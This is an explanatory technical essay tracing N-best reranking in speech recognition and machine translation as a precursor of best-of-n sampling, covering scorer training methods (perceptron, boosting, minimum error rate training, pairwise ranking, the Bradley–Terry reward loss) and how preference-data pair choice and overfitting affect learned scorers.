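# N-best reranking in speech recognition and machine translation as a precursor of best-of-n sampling

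## Choosing one output from many: the procedure in speech, translation and language models

Reranking is a way to improve the output of a system that produces text. A generator produces several candidate outputs for one input, a separately trained scorer ranks them, and the top one becomes the answer. Speech recognition researchers built such two-stage systems from about 1990, and translation researchers used the design in the early 2000s. Best-of-n sampling, which came into use with large language models around 2020, has the same outline. The language model produces n answers to a prompt, a neural network trained on human judgements scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. How much of the earlier experience applies to best-of-n sampling depends on details such as how the older generators searched for candidates.

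### How a recogniser and a translation system searched

A speech recogniser of about 2000 turned a recording into a string of acoustic measurements, roughly 40 numbers for every hundredth of a second, and then looked for the words most likely to have produced them. Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, write this as a search for the word sequence w that maximises

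p(Y | w) × P(w)

where Y stands for the measurements. An acoustic model supplies the first factor, the probability of those sounds given those words. A language model supplies the second, the probability of the words as a piece of text. In these systems it was an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from only the one to three words before it. (The n of "n-gram" has nothing to do with the n of "n-best".) In practice engineers worked with logarithms, multiplied the language model's part by a constant of about 8 to 20, and added a penalty for every word. So the total that a recogniser maximised was already a weighted sum, with weights that somebody had found by trial.

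A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 sentences of ten words, too many for any machine to score one by one. The search therefore moves through the recording from left to right and discards partial sentences in two ways. When two partial sentences reach the same point in the recording with the same last word, it keeps only the better one, because a language model that uses only the previous word will add the same amount to both scores for any continuation. It also drops any partial sentence whose score falls too far behind the current best, a method called beam search. The recogniser in *A word graph algorithm for large vocabulary continuous speech recognition* (Ortmanns, Ney and Aubert, 1997) did this pruning every ten milliseconds.

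Statistical translation systems had a similar problem, with text as input instead of sound. *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation* (Och and Ney, 2004) describes a system that also used a beam search. It split the source sentence into phrases, picked a translation for each from a set learned from bilingual texts, and arranged the translated phrases. It scored the result with a weighted sum of terms, including the probability of the chosen phrase translations, the distance that phrases had moved, the probability of the English under a three-word language model, and the length of the output. Without the length term, the translations tended to be too short.

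Koehn's lecture slides *Machine Translation* (2018) illustrate the choices in translation with the German sentence "er geht ja nicht nach hause", roughly "he is not going home". "Nach" can become "after", "to", "according to" or "in", and "hause" can become "house", "home" or "chamber". The search has to choose among these options and arrange them without access to the correct translation.

### Lists, lattices and grades

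Both searches return one sentence, but they can be changed to return several. *The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989), from BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, describes a search that keeps up to n partial sentences with different word histories at each point where the earlier search kept one. The result is an n-best list, which contains the n outputs that the generator itself scores highest for one input, in order. In a real example from the paper, the speaker said "Set chart switch resolution to high". The recogniser's first choice was "Set charts which resolution to five", and the correct sentence was fifth on a list of eight.

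Grading such a list requires a reference, a transcript or translation made by a person. Word error rate is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate an output from the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. The first choice above has three wrong words against a reference of six, so its word error rate is 50 per cent. The fourth item has only the last word wrong, so its rate is 17 per cent. The standard search looks for the most probable sentence as a whole rather than directly minimizing word error rate. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that this is not the best way to keep word errors down, especially where errors are frequent.

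A translation has many acceptable forms, so counting departures from one reference would punish good work. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe as modelled on word error rate, allows several references and gives credit for shared word sequences:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in a reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference, so an output of "home home home home" gets credit for one word in four if each reference contains "home" once. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 when the output is at least as long as the references and e^(1 − r/c) when the output length c is less than the reference length r; an output a tenth too short loses about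 a tenth of its score. All of these counts cover a whole test set, not one sentence. A higher score is better, and people usually quote it as a percentage. Papineni and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 with English-speaking readers' judgements of Chinese–English translations, though over only five translators, two of them human.

A list is an inefficient way to store alternatives because, as Schwartz and Austin (1990) noticed in *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search*, many entries differ by a single word. Ortmanns and colleagues give the example of a ten-word sentence with two possible words at each position. A list needs 1,024 entries to hold every combination, while a graph with one edge for each possible word needs 20 edges. Such a graph is called a lattice, or word graph, and every path through it is a candidate. On a task with a 20,000-word vocabulary, Ortmanns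 and colleagues found that about ten edges per spoken word were enough to keep virtually all the accuracy. According to Gales and Young, lists usually had between 100 and 1,000 entries.

Finding the best path through a lattice efficiently requires a score that breaks up into contributions from single edges or short runs of edges. Reranking an N-best list does not require this.

### Why a second pass

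Merging partial sentences makes the search possible, but it also limits what the search can take into account, because merging is safe only if the score depends on no more than the previous word or two. If the score must also reflect whether a verb agrees with a subject nine words earlier, two partial sentences with the same last word may deserve different treatment later. The search then has to keep both, and the number it keeps multiplies with each dependency of this kind. Chow and Schwartz give agreement between distant words as their example. They add that a left-to-right search needs knowledge in the form of predictions about which words can come next, and much of what we know about sentences does not take that form. Neither difficulty arises when scoring finished sentences.

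They advised applying the most powerful and least computationally demanding knowledge first. A simple language model goes into the first search because, as Schwartz and Austin put it a year later, it cuts the effective number of word choices at least tenfold with little computation. A full analysis of grammar and meaning takes more computation, usually achieves less, and can wait until a few dozen sentences remain.

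Using two stages also let separate groups build them, because only a small amount of text with some scores passes between the stages. In *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses* (1991), Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues used a Boston University recogniser that scored whole speech sounds at once and was far too slow for a full search. They let BBN's recogniser propose 20 sentences for each recording and rescored those. On the recordings they used to tune the combination, BBN's models alone got 75.7 per cent of the sentences right after rescoring, the Boston models alone 68.0, and the two together 79.3. On a fresh test set, with a simpler version of the Boston models, 73.0 per cent of sentences were right with or without the combination, and the word error rate was slightly worse with it, at 5.6 against 5.3 per cent.

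In translation, Och, Gildea and colleagues gave the clearest explanation of the motive for reranking in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004). They wanted to try a large number of features on a Chinese–English system, many of them drawn from grammatical analysis. Each new feature would have required a new search, and building an efficient search for long-range dependencies is, in their words, "a research topic in itself". So they kept the existing search, used it to produce 16,384 candidates per sentence, and reranked the top 1,000.

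One of the best features was an old, simple translation model that ignores word order. For each Chinese word, it adds up the translation probabilities over every English word in the candidate, so it needs the complete English sentence and gives a low score to a candidate that has dropped a content word. Adding this one feature raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.5. Another feature that used the whole sentence, the probability a parser assigns to it, is an obvious measure of grammaticality, but it did not help and seemed to do harm. Och and colleagues found that the parser gave the system's own faulty output a higher average probability than the human translations, partly because machine output mostly uses common words.

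A scorer can only choose from the candidates on the list. Chow and Schwartz measured how often the list contained the correct sentence, using 215 spoken sentences. The correct sentence was among the top 24 candidates in 99 per cent of cases when the first search used a fairly weak language model, but it was missing from a list of 100 about a fifth of the time when the search used none. Researchers measure this limit with the oracle, the candidate on a list that scores best against the references.

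### One notation for both procedures

Roark, Saraclar and Collins (2006), in *Discriminative n-gram language modeling*, use a notation that covers all these systems. For an input x, GEN(x) is the finite set of candidates. Each candidate y has a row of numbers Φ(x, y), its features, and each feature has a weight, with all the weights together written α. The system returns

F(x) = argmax over y in GEN(x) of Φ(x, y) · α

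The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and "argmax" means the candidate with the largest total. In their speech system, the first feature, Φ₀, is the base score, which is the log-probability the generator gives the candidate. The other features count short word sequences, such as "the the of". Och and colleagues derive the same rule from a probability model, whose denominator doesn't affect which candidate is chosen because it is the same for all of them.

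Roark and colleagues stored GEN(x) as a lattice, which was possible because their features were short word sequences. They also tried lists of 1,000 candidates and lost very little accuracy, which they found encouraging for anyone whose features are too complicated for a lattice.

Best-of-n sampling fits the notation with two substitutions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write π(· | x) for the distribution of a language model's answers to a prompt x. The candidates are n independent draws from it:

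GEN(x) = {y₁, …, yₙ}, each yᵢ drawn from π(· | x)

and the procedure returns

argmax over y in GEN(x) of r(x, y)

where r is the reward model, a neural network trained, usually on human comparisons, to give an answer a single number for quality. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the reward model in this role as a reranker.

The resemblance goes a little further than the argmax. A common way to build r is to replace a language model's output layer with a single weighted sum, so that r(x, y) is again a row of features times a row of weights. The features are now the numbers inside the network, 12,288 of them for a model of GPT-3's size. Training adjusts them along with the weights, so nobody has to think of them one at a time, as Och and colleagues did. The old reasons for a second pass also apply. The reward model grades a finished answer, and Liu and colleagues list as an advantage that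 one can add the method to almost any language model without further training, much as BBN's partners could attach their own models to its lists.

N-best search in speech recognition dates from 1989 to 1991. Its first scorers already had fitted weights, but only a few; Ostendorf and colleagues combined five quantities. Reranking with large learned scorers followed in about 2000 to 2005. Roark and colleagues, who published their first results in 2004, ended one training run with some 1.4 million weighted word sequences. Best-of-n sampling against a reward model dates from about 2020, the year of the earliest work that Liu and colleagues cite for it. Whether its inventors took the idea from reranking is a separate question.

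### A worked example

This example returns to Koehn's German sentence and assumes, with invented numbers, that a generator can produce only four translations of it. The base score is the natural logarithm of the probability the generator assigns to each translation. The scorer's numbers come from a separately trained function, and higher is better.

| Candidate | Generator's probability | Base score | Scorer | Base score + scorer |
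|---|---|---|---|---|
| he is not home | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| he is not going home | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| it goes not to house | 0.18 | −1.71 | −1.0 | −2.71 |
| he never returns home | 0.02 | −3.91 | 2.5 | −1.41 |

The generator alone returns "he is not home", which uses common words but misses the meaning. Reranking with a weight of 1 on each score returns the correct translation, "he is not going home". Choosing by the scorer alone gives "he never returns home", which is good English, but nothing in the German means "never". This scorer overrates fluent sentences, and only the generator's low score indicated the error.

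The example was chosen to show how leaving out the base score can do harm. If the scorer had ranked the correct sentence first, leaving out the base score would have done no harm, and with a poor enough generator it would have helped. The result also depends on the base score's weight. With the scorer's weight fixed at 1, reranking finds the correct sentence as long as the base score's weight is between about 0.37 and 2.15. Below that range it returns "he never returns home", and above it the sentence the generator scored highest.

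Best-of-n sampling uses only the scorer column, but it can choose only from the candidates that were drawn. With n = 4, the chance of drawing "he never returns home" at least once is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent, and the procedure selects it whenever it is drawn. The procedure returns the correct sentence about 71 per cent of the time. About 21 per cent of the time, it draws neither of these two higher-scoring candidates and returns "he is not home". With n = 100, the chance of returning "he never returns home" rises to 87 per cent.

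### Where the two procedures part

An n-best list contains distinct candidates from the top of the generator's ranking. In the example, a list of four always contains all four sentences, while four independent draws produce all four only about once in 77 attempts because the likely sentences repeat. A longer list adds candidates that the generator ranks lower, whereas additional draws come from the same distribution as the earlier ones and include rare outputs only by chance.

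In the speech and translation systems, the base score, or the separate terms that made it up, stayed in the sum as a feature with its own weight. Best-of-n sampling does not use the base score to choose among the candidates. The generator's probabilities still affect the result, because improbable answers seldom get into the sample, but the example shows that this protection weakens as n grows. In reranking, the protection does not depend on n, because a base score of −3.91 counts against a candidate equally on a list of any length.

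The scorers also learn from different evidence. For each recording, Roark and colleagues used the candidate with the lowest error rate against the human transcript as the target, and Och and colleagues set their weights to maximise BLEU on sentences with four reference translations each. A program can do this labelling, and Papineni and colleagues point out that references are a one-time expense because they can be reused for any number of new outputs. A reward model usually learns from people who read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. These comparisons give information only about differences between answers, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt would fit them equally well, and the same answer would still score highest. But an open-ended prompt often has no reference answer for a program to grade against, so a new answer that differs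 from those in the comparisons has no label until somebody reads it.

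## How the scorer is trained

Training a reranker uses graded lists of candidates to find weights that rank good candidates above bad ones. Training methods differ in which candidates they compare and how heavily they penalise a wrong order.

### The perceptron update

The simplest method is the perceptron, an algorithm that changes the weights only when the scorer makes a mistake. Roark and colleagues used it on recordings of telephone conversations. All weights on word sequences start at zero, and the algorithm takes the recordings one at a time. Let y be the candidate on the list with the fewest errors, and z the candidate that scores highest under the current weights. If y and z are the same, nothing changes. Otherwise the new weights are

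α + Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, z)

The weight of each word sequence goes up by the number of times the sequence occurs in y and down by the number of times it occurs in z. Sequences that occur equally often in both keep their weights.

The earlier example, in which BBN's recogniser turned "Set chart switch resolution to high" into "Set charts which resolution to five", shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base score is −25 for the correct sentence and −20 for the wrong one, and has a weight of 4. The other features count single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and their weights start at 0. The totals are −100 and −80, so the scorer picks the wrong sentence. The update raises the weights of the seven features found only in the correct sentence ("chart", "switch", "high", "set chart", "chart switch", "switch resolution" and "to high") to 1. It lowers the weights of the seven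 found only in the wrong sentence, such as "charts" and "which resolution", to −1. The totals become −93 and −87, which cuts the wrong sentence's lead from 20 to 6. If no other recording changes these weights in the meantime, the same update on the next pass through the data brings the totals to −86 and −94, and the scorer picks the correct sentence.

Each update in this example narrows the gap by 14, the number of features on which the two sentences differ. The number of updates a sentence needs therefore depends on the weight of the base score, which Roark and colleagues held fixed while training the perceptron. They tried five values between 0.5 and 8, and 4 worked best.

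"Which" is an ordinary word, so a negative weight on it will cause mistakes in other recordings, and training on those mistakes raises the weight again. The weights that stay negative are for sequences that the recogniser produces too often, such as "the of". A language model trained only on written text learns little about "the of", because people hardly ever write it.

A theorem limits the number of updates the perceptron makes when the candidates can be separated. Suppose that some set of weights, scaled to length 1, scores y at least δ above every other candidate on every training recording, and that no other candidate's features are further than R from those of y. Then the perceptron makes at most R²/δ² updates, however long the lists are. Roark and colleagues add that longer lists may in practice make it harder to find weights that separate the candidates by such a margin.

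They also tried using the human transcript as y instead of the best candidate on the list. Word error rate was 0.4 points worse at the best settings, and the result depended more on the weight of the base score. A likely reason is that a transcript can contain words that no candidate contains, and raising those words' weights doesn't help the scorer choose among the candidates.

### Probabilities over the whole list

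The perceptron compares y with one rival at a time. Roark and colleagues' other method uses every candidate, by turning the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(Φ(x, y) · α) / Σ exp(Φ(x, y′) · α), with the sum over all y′ in GEN(x)

It then looks for the weights that maximise

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − ‖α‖² / 2σ², with the sum over all training recordings i

The first part is the conditional log-likelihood, which is high when the best candidates get high probabilities. The second part, known as regularisation, penalises large weights to guard against overfitting. ‖α‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and a smaller σ makes the penalty stronger. A σ of 0.5 worked well.

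Leaving the penalty aside, the push on a feature's weight is the feature's count in y minus its average count over the list, weighted by the scorer's probabilities. The perceptron's update has the same form but uses the count in the top candidate instead of the average. If a scorer gives a 60 per cent probability to a wrong candidate containing "the of" once and 40 per cent to a correct one without it, the downward push on the weight of "the of" is 0.6, compared with 1 for the perceptron.

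This function has only one peak, so an optimiser cannot get stuck on a lower one. Maximising it takes far more passes through the data than the perceptron does, but many processors can share each pass. With 20 processors, about 80 passes took as long as one pass of the perceptron. Roark and colleagues combined the two methods by running the perceptron first. It gave weights to only 1.4 million of the 43.65 million word sequences in the training lattices, and the optimiser started from those sequences and weights. Training with 12 million sequences took 2,530 passes instead of 220, and the result was no better.

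The training data were 276,726 utterances, about three million words. The word error rates on two sets of new recordings were as follows.

| System and test recordings | Recogniser alone | Perceptron | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 2002 set | 39.2 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| One pass, 2003 set | 38.2 | 36.9 | 36.7 |
| With an added pass and a larger language model, 2003 set | 36.4 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
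| Full multi-pass system, 2003 set | 28.9 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Full system with more detailed acoustic models, 2003 set | 27.4 | 27.1 | 26.9 |

The best-known result is a drop in word error rate from 39.2 to 37.4 per cent on the 2002 recordings, but Roark and colleagues also used those recordings to choose their settings. On the 2003 recordings, the same method gained 1.5 points instead of 1.8. The gain was smaller still with better recognisers, at 0.9 points for the full system and 0.5 with the more detailed acoustic models. That last decline may be partly because the scorer was trained on lattices from simpler acoustic models.

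### Margins and two ways to penalise them

Michael Collins, who co-wrote the speech work, had earlier reranked the output of a parser, a program that represents the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree. His *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2000) described two training methods, and a 2005 article by Collins and Koo with the same title gave a full account. Their parser produced an average of 27 trees for each of 36,000 training sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The scorer added up the base score and more than 500,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether a tree contains a particular grammatical rule.

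Let F be the scorer's total for a tree. The margin of the best tree over rival j is

Mⱼ = F(best tree) − F(rival j)

and it is positive when the two are in the right order. The two methods minimise different penalties, or losses. For one sentence these are

logistic loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−Mⱼ))

exponential loss = Σ Sⱼ e^(−Mⱼ)

with both sums over all the rivals on the list. Sⱼ is the difference in quality between the best tree and the rival, so a serious mistake costs more than a slight one.

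The logistic loss is the negative of Roark and colleagues' log-likelihood, without the penalty on large weights. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the best candidate's probability by e^F(best tree) gives 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Mⱼ)), and the negative logarithm of that is the logistic loss. When a list has only two candidates, the sum has one term and the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)). Collins and Koo trace the use of this loss for ranking parses to work published in 1994.

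With a single rival and Sⱼ set to 1, the two losses hardly differ for a pair in the right order. At a margin of 2, the logistic loss is 0.13 and the exponential loss is 0.14. But at a margin of −3, the logistic loss is 3.05 and the exponential loss is 20.1. A few badly misplaced pairs can therefore dominate training under the exponential loss, which could be a serious disadvantage if some of the labels were wrong.

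Collins and Koo minimised the exponential loss by boosting, which changes one weight at a time and always picks the feature whose change lowers the loss most. For each feature, the program adds up the current losses of all pairs in which only the better tree has the feature, and calls the total W⁺. W⁻ is the total for pairs in which only the rival has it. The best change to the weight is then

½ log(W⁺ / W⁻)

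If W⁺ is four times W⁻, the weight goes up by 0.69. Adding a small constant to both totals keeps the result finite when one of them is zero. Pairs that are well separated contribute almost nothing to either total, so each update depends mostly on the remaining mistakes.

The logistic loss has no such formula, so training with it was much slower. On a subset of 5,934 sentences, boosting took 40 minutes for 10,000 steps, while the logistic method took 20 hours for 3,500 steps and was about as accurate. Collins and Koo therefore used the exponential loss for their main result. They measured accuracy by the F-measure, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser proposed. On held-out sentences, it rose from 88.2 to 89.75 per cent, which removes 13 per cent of the remaining error. After 90,386 steps, only 11,673 of the half-million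 features had a nonzero weight. Before the first step, Collins and Koo fitted the weight of the base score alone, and they found this crucial.

### Tuning the weights directly on BLEU

Translation researchers wanted a high BLEU score, and margins are only a substitute for it. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed optimising the evaluation measure itself. The method looks for the weights whose top candidates, one per sentence, have the highest BLEU over the tuning set as a whole. It became the standard in the field, and Och and colleagues used it to test their large collection of features.

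Ordinary optimisers follow a slope, and BLEU has none to follow. A small change in a weight usually leaves every choice as it was, until at some point one candidate overtakes another and BLEU jumps. Och's method finds those points exactly. If only one weight w changes, the total for each candidate is a straight line in w. In the earlier example with four translations of "er geht ja nicht nach hause", w can be the weight of the base score:

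- he is not home: 0.4 − 0.69w
- he is not going home: 1.5 − 1.20w
- he never returns home: 2.5 − 3.91w

The fourth candidate, "it goes not to house", never scores highest at any positive w. The leading lines cross at w = 0.37 and w = 2.15, the two limits given earlier. The top candidate stays the same between crossings, so trying one value in each of the three intervals is as good as trying every value. With a thousand sentences, the program collects the crossings from all the lists, sorts them, and computes BLEU once for each interval. Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe the result as the exact error surface for each feature.

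The search finds the exact best value for one weight at a time, so it can stop at a setting that no change to a single weight improves, even though a better combination exists. Researchers therefore started the search from several random points. They also reran the translation system with the new weights, added the new candidates to the lists, and repeated the tuning.

The line search works for a few dozen weights at most. In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May (2011) tested it on an artificial problem with 500 "sentences", 100 candidates for each, and a known set of correct weights. It could recover the weights with 10 features, but rapidly became unable to as they raised the number towards 1,000. When they added hundreds or thousands of features to real translation systems, the search chose such poor weights that BLEU fell close to zero.

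### Separating good translations from bad ones

The perceptron can handle many features, but its usual form is poorly suited to translation. A sentence has one correct parse, whereas a Chinese sentence with four reference translations may have one candidate close to the first reference and another close to the third, with no good reason to prefer either. Shen, Sarkar and Och also point out in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (2004) that a scorer trained only to put the best candidate above the rest isn't trained to order the rest, which matters because a list of 1,000 translations contains many good ones.

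The splitting algorithm sorts the candidates for a sentence by quality, labels a group at the top good and a group at the bottom bad, and ignores those in between. Whenever a good candidate's score doesn't exceed a bad one's by a set margin, the algorithm adds the good candidate's features to the weights and subtracts the bad one's. With 300 candidates in each group, one sentence would give 90,000 pairs, so the algorithm adds up the changes and updates the weights once per sentence.

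Another of their algorithms, ordinal regression, uses the order within the whole list. It compares two candidates only if they are at least 20 ranks apart and one's rank number is at most half the other's. The candidate at rank p must outscore the one at rank q by a margin proportional to 1/p − 1/q. This difference is 0.97 between the first and thirtieth candidates, but 0.01 between the fiftieth and hundredth. Training therefore focuses mostly on the top of the list, which makes sense when the system will return only one translation.

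Shen and colleagues trained on 993 Chinese sentences and tested on 878, with 1,000 candidates each. BLEU on the test sentences was as follows.

| Features | Minimum error rate training | Splitting | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from the baseline system | 31.6 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| The same 6 and 4 of the best others | 32.6 | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| A larger combination | 32.9 | 32.6 | 32.9 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is ±0.9 points, so these figures do not show that any method is better than another. Choosing better features made more difference than changing the training method. The perceptrons also did not solve the problem of scale in this experiment. With 50 added features, most of them of little use individually, splitting converged very slowly and ordinal regression had not converged after 10,000 passes.

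### Sampled pairs and the reward model's loss

Hopkins and May found a simpler way to use thousands of features. For each source sentence, their program draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates and grades the candidates with a sentence-level version of BLEU. It discards pairs whose grades differ by less than 0.05 and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. For each remaining pair, it subtracts one candidate's features from the other's and records which candidate graded higher.

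Hopkins and May give an example with the French sentence "il ne va pas" and two features. The candidate "he goes not" has feature values (2, 4) and a grade of 0.28, while "she not go" has (6, 1) and 0.12. Subtracting the second candidate's values from the first's gives (−4, 3), which is labeled "positive" because the first candidate is better. This turns the ranking problem into a classification problem, so any standard program for linear classifiers can look for weights that give positive differences a positive weighted sum. Hopkins and May used logistic regression, whose loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the better candidate's margin over the other.

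In tests on translation from Urdu, Arabic and Chinese into English, with two kinds of translation system, the method did about as well as minimum error rate training when it used 15 to 19 features. BLEU was 41.1 against 41.2 on one Arabic system, and 18.2 against 17.7 on one Urdu system. The method also ran without trouble on 6,333 features, and its test scores varied less over five repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 against 0.13.

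The comparisons that train a reward model have the same form, with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability of this preference as

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, write the loss as the average over the data of

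−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If M stands for the difference between the two rewards, then σ(M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M)), and so

−log σ(M) = log(1 + e^(−M))

Hopkins and May trained their classifier to minimise this same loss, which is Collins and Koo's logistic loss for a list of two candidates. If the preferred answer has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 1, the preference has a probability of 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

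The connection extends to the perceptron. When the scorer is a weighted sum of features, a training step on this loss adds a multiple of

σ(−M) × (Φ(x, y⁺) − Φ(x, y⁻))

to the weights. If the rejected answer is far ahead, σ(−M) is close to 1 and the step has the form of the perceptron's update. If the preferred answer is far ahead, σ(−M) is close to 0 and the weights barely move. The perceptron switches abruptly between updating and not updating, while the logistic loss changes the size of the step gradually.

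### Labels, features and the base score

Two scorers trained with the same loss can still learn different things because their labels carry different information. The program that labels a reranker's data measures how much better one candidate is than another, though BLEU does so imperfectly. Collins and Koo's Sⱼ and Hopkins and May's choice of pairs both depend on the size of that difference. A few early rankers learned from human ratings instead. By contrast, a person who picks one of two answers usually says only which is better.

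People also disagree, which affects the size of the rewards. If 80 per cent of readers prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, so the difference reflects how widely readers agree. A program always ranks the same two candidates the same way, so when it makes the comparisons, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The margin keeps growing until regularisation, conflicting pairs or the end of training stops it.

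The scorers also differ in their features. With fixed features and a weighted sum, a good optimiser will approach the lowest possible logistic loss from any starting point. This is not guaranteed when training also changes the numbers inside a neural network. An engineer can also easily look up a linear scorer's weight on a feature such as "the of". But the difference is one of degree. In their experiments on real prompts, Pukdee and colleagues kept a language model's internal numbers fixed and trained only the final weighted sum. This is a linear scorer with the logistic loss, like Hopkins and May's, except that a neural network supplies the features.

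In the speech and parsing work, the margin includes the generator's own score, so a pair that the generator already ranks correctly by a wide margin produces a small loss and has little effect on training. The perceptron makes no update for a recording when the best candidate is already on top. Training therefore fits the other weights to correct the errors of one particular generator. A reward model's margin doesn't include the generator's score, so the network has to learn the whole ordering, including the parts that the generator already gets right.

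### How the choice of pairs changes the reward

Collins and Koo compared the best tree with every rival, Shen and colleagues left out the middle of the list, and Hopkins and May kept the pairs with the largest differences, using settings they had found by trial and error. People who collect data for reward models must also choose which answers to compare. A common procedure is to draw N answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. (This N need not equal the n later used for best-of-n sampling.) Pukdee and colleagues worked out what reward the Bradley–Terry loss produces from such data.

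The mathematics is simplest if the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward is then

r(x, y) = log(P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)) + c(x)

P_base is the probability that the generator produces y in one draw, P_best is the probability that y is the best of N draws, and c(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt. Suppose that there are very many possible answers, each of them rare, and let F(y) be the share of the generator's answers that are no better than y. The ratio is then about N × F(y)^(N − 1), and the difference in reward between answers y and y′ is

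(N − 1) × log(F(y) / F(y′))

The reward therefore depends on an answer's rank among the generator's answers, and not on how much better it is than the next one. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of N separate draws, the difference becomes

(N − 1) × [log(F(y) / F(y′)) + log((1 − F(y′)) / (1 − F(y)))]

For N = 4, these formulas give the following differences in reward.

| Answers compared | Best against random | Best against worst |
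|---|---|---|
| Better than 90% against better than 50% | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Better than 99% against better than 90% | 0.3 | 7.2 |

Both kinds of data lead to the correct order, but real training data is limited and leaves errors in the rewards, which can reverse a difference of 0.3 more easily than one of 7.2. The second row matters most for best-of-n sampling, which chooses among the best of many answers. In the usual procedure, where both answers come from the same N answers, the better one always wins, so no finite reward is optimal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards are bounded, the result approaches the formulas above as N grows.

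A larger N widens all these gaps but makes the comparisons less varied. With a large N, the preferred answer is nearly always one of the generator's best, and pairs of middling answers become rare. If the rejected answer is also the worst of N, almost all the data compare the two extremes and provide little direct evidence about the answers in between.

The best N therefore depends on the number of comparisons. In an artificial task, a large N gave better accuracy with few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues then used real prompts, answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and an existing reward model as the judge. With N = 16, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The larger N needed a quarter as many comparisons but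 twice as many generated answers. On these prompts, a small N never gave better accuracy than a large one. The reward model's judgments were always consistent, so the experiment does not cover disagreement among human readers.

The generator's output distribution also matters, because the gap between two answers grows with the share of outputs that fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues changed that share by making answers from certain quality ranges more or less frequent before drawing four per prompt. On a safety dataset, where the reward model had to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems. The generator was already good at these problems, and the test required telling correct solutions from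 plausible wrong ones, so extra comparisons among excellent answers helped little.

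## Scorers that overfit their training lists

A scorer has to choose well from lists it wasn't trained on. It has overfitted if it does worse on those lists because its training data were too few or unlike the data it is used on. A scorer trained on too few lists can learn coincidences. If "Tuesday" happens to occur in the best candidate for three recordings and in none of the rivals, training raises the word's weight, although it has nothing to do with accuracy. If the training lists are unrepresentative, the scorer learns patterns that hold in those lists but not in later ones.

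A scorer can also fail because it has learned the wrong target. If the labels favour short translations, the scorer will too, and more labels from the same source will only make it do so more reliably. Comparing its performance on training lists and new lists, by the same measure, can usually distinguish this failure from overfitting. An overfitted scorer does better on its training lists, while a scorer with the wrong target may do equally well on both, and its fault appears only when someone grades its choices by a different measure.

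### More features than words

In the summer of 2003, a team at Johns Hopkins University spent six weeks adding grammatical features to the Chinese–English system described earlier. The project's final report, *Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004), describes one experiment with tens of thousands of features. Like the experiment by Shen and colleagues, it used 993 Chinese training sentences with 1,000 candidates each, and a perceptron that learned to separate good candidates from bad ones. In this experiment, those were the top and bottom 30 per cent of each list. The perceptron learned one set of weights for all sentences and a separate threshold for each sentence. The thresholds were used only in training, because a threshold shared by all of a sentence's candidates cannot change their order.

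The system translated in phrases. For each pair of matching phrases, the team replaced the words with their parts of speech and made yes-or-no features of the Chinese sequence, the English sequence and the two together. This gave about 30,000 features, although the training sentences contained only about 25,000 words. A typical candidate had 31 of these features. Another version used about 65,000 fragments of the English candidates' parse trees.

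| Features | BLEU on training sentences | BLEU on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 part-of-speech sequences | 34.2 | 30.9 |
| About 65,000 parse-tree fragments | 30.3 | 30.5 |

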